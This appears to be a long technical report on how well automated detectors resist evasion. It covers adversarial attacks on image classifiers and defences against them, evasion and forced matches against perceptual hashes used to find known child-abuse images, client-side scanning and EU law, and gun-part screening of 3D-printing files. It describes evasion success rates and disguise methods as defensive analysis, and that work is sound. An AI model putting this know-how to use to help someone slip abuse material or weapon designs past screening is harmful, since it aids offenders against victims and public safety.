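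Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a single leading conference in 2018, all of which were claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. When the researchers adapted their attacks to this, six of the seven kept between 0% and 9% accuracy on altered pictures, and the seventh kept 55%. These figures are for each method alone, although some inventors had combined theirs with adversarial training, which means training the network on altered pictures. The two defences that did not spoil the gradient were both forms of adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps.

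Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a spoiled gradient. For example, something is wrong with a test if an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access, or if allowing bigger changes to the image doesn't produce more errors. Other researchers began to accept defences as robust if they showed none of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can spoil the gradient without showing the signs, so their absence doesn't prove robustness.

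The share of defences that their inventors tested against attacks tailored to them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated thirteen defences from this better-tested generation, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended or baseline model. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the inventors had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One of the thirteen deliberately masked its gradients, although a paper had explained two years earlier why this fails. Several others were combined with adversarial training and ended up weaker than adversarial training alone, probably because the training had used a weak attack.

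Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their success in breaking all thirteen is not an estimate of how many defences across the field would fail. They also didn't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. But they contacted the inventors of every defence, and all who answered accepted that the attacks worked.

### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

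The failures raise the question of whether detecting altered pictures is easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021) addressed it with a proof in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The detector in his proof is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on a picture x up to distance e if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within e of x, either gives the correct label or refuses.

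Suppose someone has such a detector. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never refuses and withstands changes up to e/2. The classifier receives a picture z, which is x after a change of at most e/2, and does the following:

1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all pictures within e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that one.
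3. If there is no such picture, it guesses.

If the detector is robust on a picture x, the third step never happens, because x lies within e/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any picture the search finds is within e/2 of z, and z is within e/2 of x, so the picture found is within e of x. Within that distance the detector either gives the correct label or refuses. It did not refuse this picture, so its label is correct.

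The argument comes from error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a group, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid group. Similarly, the changes to a picture that can be detected are about twice as large as those that can be corrected. The proof also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust to changes of size up to e/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust up to e, though this detector will refuse some unaltered pictures.

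The classifier in the proof is too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and if each may change by up to 4 brightness steps either way, the classifier has 9³⁰⁷² pictures to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The proof is still useful for checking claims about detectors, though it doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. One published detector claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes up to a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy up to 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Tramèr did the same calculation for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any in existence. Either these detectors were an unrecognized breakthrough or the claims were wrong, and most had been tested only against fixed attacks.

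Tramèr acknowledges that this reasoning has a gap, because slow classifiers may be capable of much more robustness than fast ones, which would make the claims less surprising. He thinks this unlikely because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack training data rather than computing time, and his construction needs no extra data. This is a good reason to doubt the claims, but it does not prove them false. Passing the check also does not show that a detector works, since one of the two detectors that passed was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated. The proof requires a measure of distance in which going directly from one image to another is never longer than going through a third. The usual measure for stickers, the number of adjoining pixels they cover, does not meet this requirement, so the result does not apply to them.

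### What adversarial training achieves and costs

Adversarial training is the one early defence that has lasted. The designer looks for weights w that

minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y; w)

where L is the network's error on a picture x with correct label y, and the maximum is over every change δ that the attacker may make. In practice a program attacks the network throughout training and feeds it the altered pictures with their correct labels. The network learns to resist the kind of change it practised on. Athalye and colleagues point out that it gains only limited resistance to changes of other kinds.

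Accuracy under attack has risen steadily but slowly, from 47% in 2018 to 75% on the same benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the 75% figure for the most robust of 98 models in RobustBench, a public catalogue, when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 3%. The figure is an upper limit, because it comes from a standard set of four attacks and a better attack could lower it.

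Bunzel mainly examines how much adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Papers on robust models usually report that accuracy, but seldom the accuracy of a comparable model without adversarial training. He compared 186 adversarially trained models from the catalogue with ordinary ones. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet is a much larger collection with 1,000 kinds.

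| Benchmark and largest change | Models | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Loss against an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

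About half the comparisons use an ordinary model of similar design because Bunzel had no figure for the exact counterpart. Among exact matches alone, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points, so the finding doesn't depend on the approximations. Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point. None of the 186 models is newer than 2024, so the table may overstate the loss for the latest ones.

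Training harder for robustness brings little further gain. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares versions of a fairly small network on CIFAR-10. When one method trained the network against a stronger attacker, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under attack rose from 50.7% to 50.9%.

For a company that screens millions of files, losing several points of accuracy could be ruinous, because nearly all the additional errors would be false alarms. A detector that makes a single yes-or-no decision may lose less accuracy than a classifier that chooses among 1,000 labels, and its operator can adjust the decision threshold. Still, an operator who expects few adversarial edits has good reason to prefer the ordinary model.

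### Proofs that no small change will work

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since it shows only that known attacks fail. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the classifier's answer for a particular picture. One way to get such a proof is to limit how quickly the classifier's score can change as the picture changes. If a change of length r never moves the score by more than K × r, where K is called the Lipschitz constant, then a picture whose score is a distance s from the threshold keeps its classification under every change shorter than s/K.

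When changes are measured by straight-line distance, the linear detector's K is the length of its list of weights, √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. A picture that scores 0.5 above the threshold is therefore safe against every change shorter than 0.5. The evader's change of 0.01 per pixel has length 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and the change succeeded.

For a deep network, the simplest bound on K is the product of the bounds for its layers. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the bound is 1,024 even if the whole network never stretches a difference that far, and the certified distance shrinks to almost nothing. Designers therefore build networks from layers that do not stretch differences at all. Such networks used to be small, mostly below 32 million weights, and did badly on large datasets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to between one and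 two billion weights. They report a gain of up to 8% in certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier networks of this type, and no sign yet that further growth has stopped helping.

Randomised smoothing works with any existing model. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and lets the model vote. A small change to the picture can shift the vote only slightly, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, gives the certified distance as

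(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the vote for the first and second label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the distance is about 0.64. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The program also has to run the model many times for each picture, and because it estimates the vote from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and networks with a limited K are currently the best methods for changes measured by straight-line distance.

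Certified distances are still short. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of the changes to all 3,072 pixel values. The best of them certified 70% of pictures at a distance of 0.5, 44% at 2 and 29% at 3. A distance of 3 lets an attacker change three values from zero to full brightness, or all of them by a quarter of one brightness step. The paper reports that its own method does better and runs nearly ten times faster.

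### Whether real evaders need tiny changes

Critics of this research have long questioned its relevance to actual evasion. Someone who wants a prohibited picture to pass a filter usually doesn't care whether anyone notices the edit, as long as the picture is still worth having. The phishing pages described earlier, for example, relied on simple image edits. A model that withstands every change of 8 brightness steps may still fail when someone crops, rotates or draws on the picture, so a good score on the standard benchmarks is weak evidence that the model will catch such evaders.

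Zhang and colleagues quote the criticism with some sympathy, but describe situations in which invisibility does matter. A person who asks an assistant whether a news photograph is genuine sees the same picture, and would distrust the answer if the picture had obviously been doctored. A dishonest seller who alters a product photograph so that a shopping assistant will recommend the product may later have to explain the photograph to an auditor. A picture altered to get past a content filter has to look harmless only to the model, and must still clearly show the prohibited content to the people who want it.

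The objection also has less force when a detector fails the tiny-change test than when it passes. An evader who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a detector that fails the test also fails against anyone with more freedom and equal access to the model. Most of the tests above gave the attacker a full copy of the model, which an evader facing a filter on a company's own servers doesn't have. But in the commercial results of 2026, the edits worked without a copy at least 22% of the time. An operator can reasonably treat a failure on tiny changes as a warning, weighted by how many evaders would take the trouble to make them, and should test separately for the crude edits that most evaders will use.

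## Matching known abuse images with perceptual hashes

Images of child sexual abuse often circulate for years after they are first reported. Platforms look for these known images by catalogue matching. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that receives platforms' reports of abuse material, keeps a list of hashes, which are short codes computed from confirmed abuse images. A platform computes a hash of each uploaded image and checks it against the list, so it doesn't need to keep copies of the abuse images. According to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an analysis of platforms' transparency data, all the organisations it covered except Apple, Quora and possibly Omegle scan uploads with some kind of perceptual hash, typically Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

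### Exact and perceptual hashes

NCMEC uses both cryptographic and perceptual hashes. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, finds exact copies of a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code, so two files with the same code are almost certainly identical. MD5 codes have 128 bits, and the chance that two unrelated files share one by accident is one in 2¹²⁸. In 2023, NCMEC told Congress that images with the same MD5 code are identical. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* calls this false, because people can deliberately build different files that share a code. Accidental matches are still rare enough for operators to ignore. However, exact matching misses altered copies, even when a website has only compressed the photograph.

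A perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look alike. Three of them dominate the debate:

| Hash | Company and year | Length of the code | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft, 2009 | 1,152 bits | Fixed arithmetic, which Microsoft has never published |
| PDQ | Meta, 2019 | 256 bits | Fixed arithmetic, published |
| NeuralHash | Apple, 2021 | 96 bits | A neural network |

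PDQ is an enlarged version of an older open-source hash called pHash, which is simple enough to follow step by step:

1. The program turns the picture grey, blurs it slightly and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. It measures how strongly the small picture resembles each of a set of wave patterns, from broad waves to fine ripples.
3. It keeps the results for 64 of the broadest patterns and finds their median, the middle value.
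4. It writes a 1 for every result above the median and a 0 for every other, which gives a code of 64 bits.

The second step is the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. Apart from a constant factor, the result for the pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is

c(u, v) = Σ p(x, y) × cos(π(2x + 1)u/64) × cos(π(2y + 1)v/64)

where p(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 31, and the sum runs over all 1,024 pixels. The program keeps the results for u and v from 1 to 8.

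The code survives ordinary copying because of these steps. Stronger compression mostly damages fine detail, which the program has already discarded. Brightening every pixel by the same amount changes only c(0, 0), which measures average brightness and is not among the 64 results. Raising the contrast multiplies all 64 results and their median by the same factor, so each result stays on the same side of the median. PDQ uses a similar method with a 64 by 64 picture and 256 wave patterns.

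### The distance threshold

To compare two codes, a program counts the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Here is an invented example with codes of 16 bits:

| Picture | Code | Distance from the listed code |
|---|---|---|
| Listed picture | 1011 0010 1110 0100 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 1011 0110 1100 0100 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 1010 0110 1010 | 8 |

The copy's code differs from the original's at the sixth and eleventh bits, a distance of 2. If the operator flags every distance of 3 or less, the detector flags the copy and passes the unrelated picture. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) reports about 50 million comparisons between unrelated photographs. For most hashes, including PDQ, pHash and NeuralHash, the codes differed in about half their bits on average, as they would if each bit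 were a coin toss.

If each bit were as random as a coin toss, 16-bit codes would produce far too many accidental matches. Of the 65,536 possible codes, 697 lie within 3 bits of any given code, so an unrelated picture matches a particular entry about 1% of the time. If the list has 100 entries, about two in three unrelated pictures will match at least one of them. A long list therefore needs long codes or a strict threshold. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) cites a size of 47.2 million for NCMEC's database.

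### How many altered copies escape

Jain and colleagues wrote when governments and companies were proposing to scan pictures on users' phones, so they assumed that attackers could compute the hash of any picture as often as they liked without a platform noticing.

Researchers tested pHash, PDQ and three other published hashes, but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. In each of ten rounds, they drew 1,000 photographs at random from a list of 100,000 and altered each one until its code differed from the original's by more than the threshold for a match. They succeeded every time against four of the hashes and failed once in 10,000 attempts against the fifth. The altered photographs still showed the same content.

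A looser threshold forces the attacker to change the picture more, but it also flags more innocent images. Jain and colleagues estimated how many PDQ would wrongly flag if it scanned the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017. It would flag about 1 million a day at the strictest of three thresholds, 130 million at the next, and 1.6 billion at the loosest, which is more than a third of everything sent. Even at the loosest threshold, and with a longer list of 500,000 entries, 23.4% of the altered images escaped PDQ. These figures depend on the thresholds the researchers chose, and an operator with a stricter one would flag fewer innocent images but be easier to evade.

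Adding altered versions to the list would not help much either. The researchers made 50 altered versions of each of 100 photographs, and the versions' codes were typically about as far from one another as from the original's code. An operator who had listed one altered version would therefore often miss another.

### Why a second study reached the opposite verdict

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, concluded that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash withstand these attacks well, and that earlier critics had ignored the limits real attackers face. In their tests, the attacker could see the hash of any picture but was limited to 5,000 queries per image. An attack succeeded if it changed at least 30% of the hash's bits while keeping the damage to the picture below a fixed cap. They tried six attacks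 on 100 photographs, then repeated two of the attacks against a defence that flips a tenth of the hash's bits at random.

| Hash | Images that escaped, most successful attack | Images that escaped with random flips |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 92% | 27% |
| NeuralHash | 28% | 2% |
| PDQ | 1% | 0% |

The paper's conclusion fits PDQ but is hard to reconcile with its result for PhotoDNA, the most widely used of the three. The random flips helped, but they also move the hashes of genuine copies further from those on the list, so an operator using them would have to accept more missed copies or a looser threshold.

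For PDQ, the number of look-ups explains most of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues allowed up to 8 million per image, 1,600 times as many as Madden and colleagues. At Jain and colleagues' loosest threshold, which required changing 35% of the code, 73% of the images escaped PDQ with damage within the cap that Madden and colleagues later set. The other 27% needed larger changes, so the cap accounts for that part of the disagreement. Both studies required a similar change to the code, so that requirement explains little.

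The realistic limit on an attacker's attempts depends on where the detector runs. Someone who uploads pictures to a platform never sees the code and risks a police report with every failure, so even 5,000 attempts would be reckless. Someone with a copy of the hash program can make as many attempts as they like. Madden and colleagues chose a low limit partly because their copies of the programs ran slowly, which wouldn't stop a patient attacker.

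Copies of PhotoDNA have leaked, and its design is now largely known too. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) published a mathematical description of a function that produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. Using that description, they could alter images to escape detection in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. CyberInsider reported that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use.

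### Strengthening existing hashes

Replacing a hash takes a lot of work, because every organisation that shares a list has to change its software and recompute the codes from the original images. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to protect eight existing deep hashes, including NeuralHash, without retraining them. A deep hash is one that a neural network computes.

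The DualShield system has two parts. The first uses randomised smoothing, a method developed for image classifiers that adds noise to the input and takes a vote over the results. DualShield applies it to comparing an uploaded picture with a listed one, adding noise to both. In the second part, the platform makes faint changes to a picture before publishing it so that later copies will match it more reliably.

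| Protection | Escapes, attacker with full access | Escapes, attacker without access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Noise and voting | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Noise, voting and changes before publication | 11.8% | 1.3% |

Much of the improvement comes from changing the images before publication. A platform can do this for a photographer's portfolio, but not for abuse images that are already circulating when investigators find them. The middle row is therefore the better guide for known abuse material, and it shows hardly any gain against an attacker without access. Noise and voting also require the original pictures as well as their codes, and many comparisons for each pair, which would be a heavy burden for a list of millions.

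The averages also include one hash that matched every pair of unrelated images, with or without DualShield, which makes it useless however well it resists evasion. Without it, the 11.8% would be 13.5%. DualShield made some of the other hashes less accurate. One missed 0.5% of copies after ordinary changes such as compression, but 23.6% with DualShield. Sun and colleagues also prove that no change below a certain size can defeat the voting, but that size is much smaller than the changes the hashes usually withstood in tests.

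### Innocent pictures that match

The opposite failure is a match between a listed image and an innocent one. It can happen by accident or because somebody arranged it.

The European Commission has cited an estimate that PhotoDNA makes a false match no more than once in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced the estimate to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, and found that the report does not explain how he reached it. They then compared 202,599 unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces with one another, about 20.5 billion pairs. PhotoDNA wrongly matched one pair at the stricter of two thresholds from earlier research and 32 at the looser one. If the estimate refers to single comparisons, the first result is close to it and the second is roughly 80 times worse. A platform compares each upload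 with a list of perhaps millions of known images, so the chance of a false match per upload is much higher than the chance per comparison.

Faces seem to cause the wrong matches. Neither PhotoDNA nor NeuralHash produced any among the same number of pictures without people. Portraits share a layout, so many of NeuralHash's 96 bits tend to be the same for all of them and do little to tell them apart. An ideal 96-bit hash would need about 280 trillion pictures before an accidental match became likely, but NeuralHash produced its first accidental match after about 70,000 portraits. Apple reproduced all of the researchers' results.

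Celebrity portraits are more alike than the pictures people usually upload, so the test probably overstates the everyday rate of wrong matches. At the stricter threshold, 0.001% of the portraits were involved in a wrong match. The same rate on the 9.6 billion items Microsoft processed in 2024 would mean 96,000 wrong matches, almost four times the number of items it identified as abuse material. Microsoft's reviewers may have removed some wrong matches before the company counted, but Google's reviewers rejected only a small share of flagged items that year, which also suggests a low rate in practice.

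The same study found that PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of pairs of similar images at the stricter threshold and 17.8% at the looser one, while earlier work had claimed under 1%. But some of those pairs were separate photographs of a person in nearly the same pose, which a system for finding known images doesn't need to match.

A forced match is a picture that someone has altered so that its code equals, or nearly equals, that of a listed image. Madden and colleagues never produced one within their limits, but Deryck and colleagues, who knew the mathematics, did so almost every time. An attacker could send such a picture to an enemy, or flood a platform with them to exhaust its reviewers. The attacker would first need a code from the list, and *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* describes a leak of a PhotoDNA list as a credible start to such an attack. A reviewer who opens the picture will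 see that it is harmless, so the danger is greatest where a company suspends accounts automatically. Many people sign in to dozens of services with one account, so losing it can be devastating.

### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. The phone would compute each picture's NeuralHash and compare it, in encrypted form, with a list from child safety organisations. Apple could decrypt the matching pictures only after an account passed a set number of matches. A person would then review them and, if they showed abuse, Apple could report the user. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

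Requiring several matches can greatly reduce errors. If a hash wrongly matches one innocent photograph in a million, someone who stores 20,000 photographs would have an expected 0.02 wrong matches. About 2% of such people would have at least one wrong match, while the chance of five or more is about 0.02⁵/120, or roughly one in 40 billion.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent. That may not be true for an album full of portraits, given how NeuralHash treats faces, and it would not be true for five forced matches from the same sender. The rule also doesn't stop evasion. Jain and colleagues modelled people who each shared 1,000 images, and found that offenders whose 100 illegal images had all been altered were about as likely to reach a given number of matches as people who had shared nothing illegal.

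Researchers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software soon after the announcement and showed that they could easily force matches. Privacy advocates objected that a government could demand additions to the list. Apple withdrew the plan, but according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, NeuralHash remains on its devices for an undisclosed purpose.

### Scanning on the device or on a server

Pictures shared on a platform pass through its server, where the operator controls the detector and can limit attempts to test it. Scanning there requires the platform to read the pictures, but in end-to-end encrypted services such as Signal and WhatsApp, only the sender and the recipient can.

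Scanning on the device, often called client-side scanning, checks the picture before the phone encrypts it. But it gives every user, including offenders, a copy of the detector, and with it the unlimited look-ups that Jain and colleagues assumed an attacker would have. Some designs would also put the list of codes for known images on every phone. Deryck and colleagues recovered the rough shapes in a picture from its PhotoDNA code, so distributing the list widely would threaten victims' privacy.

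Supporters consider the objections exaggerated. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection says that such a system checks only pictures that someone is sending, and compares the check to virus scanning. Critics reply that encryption is meant to protect what people send. A group of cryptographers and security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

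The leak of PhotoDNA weakens the technical case for scanning on servers rather than on users' devices, because an offender can now test altered images on a private copy wherever the platform scans. Server scanning still has an advantage if the operator changes the hash, since nobody outside the company would have the new one.

### What matching finds and what it cannot find

Platforms publish how much they find, such as Microsoft's 26,000 items in 2024, but they don't know how much they miss. There is no public estimate of the share of known images in circulation that matching catches. Measuring that share would require reviewers to check a sample of uploads independently of the matching tool. The sample would have to be very large because the images are so rare, and the review would be hard to arrange lawfully.

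New images aren't on any list, so finding them requires a classifier, which makes more errors than matching and is as vulnerable to adversarial edits as other image classifiers. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that more than 600 scientists and privacy experts from 34 countries told the EU in December 2026 that nobody can currently build a reliable detector of new images and grooming with error rates below a few percent. A 2% false positive rate on WhatsApp's 4.5 billion daily images would mean 90 million false alarms a day. Classifiers are more practical for choosing which images reviewers see first, and once a reviewer confirms a new image, its code can be added to the list.

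### The EU rules on scanning

EU privacy law generally forbids messaging companies to inspect private messages, but a temporary exemption from 2021 let them look for abuse material voluntarily. It lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306, according to Mondaq's legal summary *Chat Control*. Accounts of the next vote, in July, differ. Mondaq reports a second rejection, by 311 to 228, while Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that Parliament accepted an extension if it left out encrypted messages. Later that month, the EU restored the exemption until April 2028, but not for end-to-end encrypted messages.

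Negotiations over a permanent law have gone on since 2022. The Commission's original proposal would have let authorities order companies, including those with encrypted services, to scan. By the start of December 2026 the negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content and were arguing mainly about voluntary scanning. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable, at least nine governments want it to cover known images, new images and grooming, while some others would accept only known images. Parliament wants searches limited to known images and specific users, and approved in advance. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, thinks searching only suspects' messages would be a mistake, given the scale of the problem.

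The negotiators planned to meet again on 8 December. If they fail to agree, companies may continue to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until the exemption expires in April 2028.

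## Tests of gun-part detection in 3D-printing files

Designs for printable gun parts circulate online as files, so a detector can check files against a list of designs, much as a platform checks pictures against a list. A New York law of 2026 and a bill in California would require 3D printers to make a similar check. In WTOP News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an employee of Physna, which sells software for searching shapes, calls the method mature. Critics in the same article expect that people will alter their designs and that harmless objects will set off the detector. A 2026 study from a Columbia University lab seems to support the employee, as the lab's detector made almost no mistakes. The critics seem to have support from another 2026 study, in which researchers in China found that commercial services for generating 3D models flagged almost none of the researchers'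 requests for harmful objects.

### From drawing to printed object

A designer draws an object in a computer-aided design (CAD) program. Each program has its own file format, so the designer usually exports the object as a mesh, a surface made of triangles, most often in the STL format. *SAMS* (Roscoe, Hovany and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting tampering in printing files, describes an STL file as a list of triangles. Each triangle has three corner points and an arrow that shows which side faces outwards. A cube needs 12 triangles, which takes 144 numbers because each corner and each arrow has three coordinates. None of these numbers records what the cube is for.

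A slicer, a program that normally runs on the user's computer, cuts the mesh into thin layers and writes the printer's instructions in a language called G-code. *QuietPrint* (2026), a paper on preventing eavesdroppers from reconstructing a design from the printer's sound, gives the example "G0 X6", which moves the nozzle to the 6 mm mark along one axis without releasing any plastic. The printer follows these commands to build the object layer by layer. A detector could work at any of these steps, but the shape is easier to identify at some than at others.

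| Step | What exists at this point | What a detector can learn |
|---|---|---|
| CAD file | An editable drawing in the program's own format | The whole shape, if the detector can read that format |
| Mesh | The triangles of the surface | The whole shape |
| Slicer | The mesh, the print size and the printer settings | The whole shape at the size the user will print |
| G-code | The movements of the nozzle | The shape, after the detector has rebuilt it from the movements |
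| Printing | A partly built object | Only the layers printed so far |

Roscoe and colleagues recommend checking the mesh before it reaches the slicer, because almost any CAD program can export one and finding a fault at that stage saves plastic and time. They were worried about sabotage, such as a hidden hollow that weakens a part, but the same reasons apply to a search for gun parts. G-code, the slicer's output, is harder to use because the printer's movements for the same object change when the user turns it on its side or chooses thicker layers.

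### An early attempt with 22 models

In *C3PO*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) tried to recognise objects from G-code. They placed 22 models, including guns, gun-like objects and ordinary things, in 216 orientations each. They then plotted the points in the G-code where the nozzle starts its movements, as seen from above, the front and the side. With rotated and mirrored copies, this gave 62,200 images in ten classes, such as pistol, revolver, gun part, toy gun, horse and cup. A small neural network trained on five-sixths of the images classified 93.6% of the rest correctly.

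The researchers divided the images at random between training and test sets. Each model supplied about 2,800 images on average, so the network had almost certainly seen every test object from many other angles. The 93.6% therefore measures how well the network recognises a familiar object from a new angle, and is weak evidence of how well it would recognise a pistol that was not among the 22 models. It also counts mistaking a revolver for a pistol the same as mistaking a cup for a pistol, although only the second error would inconvenience someone using a printer that screens for guns.

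The group reported a higher figure, 98.16%, for a companion collection of 61,340 smaller images from 30 models, described in *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018). They had removed by hand the images in which a person could not recognise the object. A printer would have to check users' files even when they are hard to recognise, so the result overstates how well the network would work in practice. The pistol class also included a prop gun alongside models named after real makes, so the network was learning what pistols look like rather than which ones would fire.

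In a second experiment, Li and colleagues simulated the images that cameras inside the printer would capture after every five layers. Another network processed the images in order and classified the object once its confidence passed a set threshold. At the strictest threshold it was right 78.4% of the time, but it needed an average of 71 images. A typical print produced about 100, so the printer would already have made most of the object. At the loosest threshold it classified the object after 19 images and was right 15% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. Real cameras would also face poor light and a nozzle that blocks the view.

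### The Columbia benchmark

The most favourable evidence comes from *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, which Columbia's Geometry and the City Lab published in 2026 to help officials judge whether the technology for printer laws exists. The lab tested detectors at the slicer, which it considers the easiest place for detection because the complete model is available there. It collected 28 designs of one kind of device, a small part that converts a semi-automatic Glock handgun into a fully automatic weapon.

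The lab then wrote programs that disguise a file while keeping it printable. They rotate or move the object, add slight noise to its surface, rebuild the surface from different triangles, store the same data in a different order, or add broken geometry meant to crash a poorly written checker. This produced about 9,200 device shapes, an average of about 330 per design. The lab also gathered about 4,400 benign shapes, scans of everyday objects and mechanical parts. It kept roughly 4,000 device shapes and 1,000 benign ones out of training and used them to test four detectors.

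| Detector | How it works | AUC | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric signature | Compares the frequencies at which a surface would vibrate with those of the listed devices | 1.0000 | 107 ms |
| Multi-view neural network | Classifies pictures of the object taken from many angles | 0.9989 | 119 ms |
| PointNet, a neural network for 3D shapes | Classifies a sample of points from the surface | 0.9938 | 46 ms |
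| File hashing | Looks for exact copies of listed files | 0.50 | 1 ms |

The geometric signature raised no false alarms on the 1,000 benign files and missed 2 of the 4,000 or so devices. Its AUC was 0.99999809, which means it gave the benign shape the higher score in only about eight of the roughly four million possible pairs of one device and one benign shape. None of the disguises brought the signature or either network below about 99%.

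File hashing did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50, because any edit to a file changes its hash. If hashing catches a share d of the devices and never flags a benign file, its AUC is (1 + d)/2, so a result of 0.50 means that almost none of the test files exactly matched a listed one. Hashing would do somewhat better in actual use, since it catches anyone who prints a listed file unchanged.

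According to 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printer Gun Screening Laws Tested by Technical and Enforcement Doubts*, Michael Weinberg, who has worked on 3D-printing policy for more than a decade, argues that matching files against a list is fragile because a small alteration changes a file's digital signature without affecting what the part does. This is true of file hashes, but the geometric signature withstood the alterations that the Columbia lab tried, so this common objection doesn't apply to every kind of matching.

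Weinberg also points out that most consumer printers lack the computing power to analyse shapes. The lab ran everything on a MacBook Air, so its times are a fair guide to how long the analysis would take in a slicer on a laptop. A printer's own processor would probably take much longer.

### A shape's vibration frequencies

A bell rings at particular frequencies that depend on its shape. The geometric signature is a list of similar numbers for the surface of a part, which a program calculates from the mesh. The numbers are eigenvalues of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, written Δ, which measures how the value of something at one point on a surface compares with its average nearby. A pattern f is a natural vibration of the surface if Δ changes only its size and sign, so that

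Δf = −λf

The number λ is the eigenvalue, and the frequency of the vibration is proportional to its square root.

On a sphere the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let the radius be 1 and let θ be the angle between a point and the north pole. Take the pattern f = cos θ, which is 1 at the north pole, 0 at the equator and −1 at the south pole. For patterns that depend only on θ,

Δf = (1/sin θ) × d/dθ (sin θ × df/dθ)

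The slope df/dθ is −sin θ, so the expression in brackets is −sin²θ. Its slope is −2 sin θ cos θ, and dividing by sin θ leaves −2 cos θ, which is −2f, so the eigenvalue is 2. The eigenvalues of the sphere's patterns are l(l + 1), where l is a whole number, which gives 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and so on.

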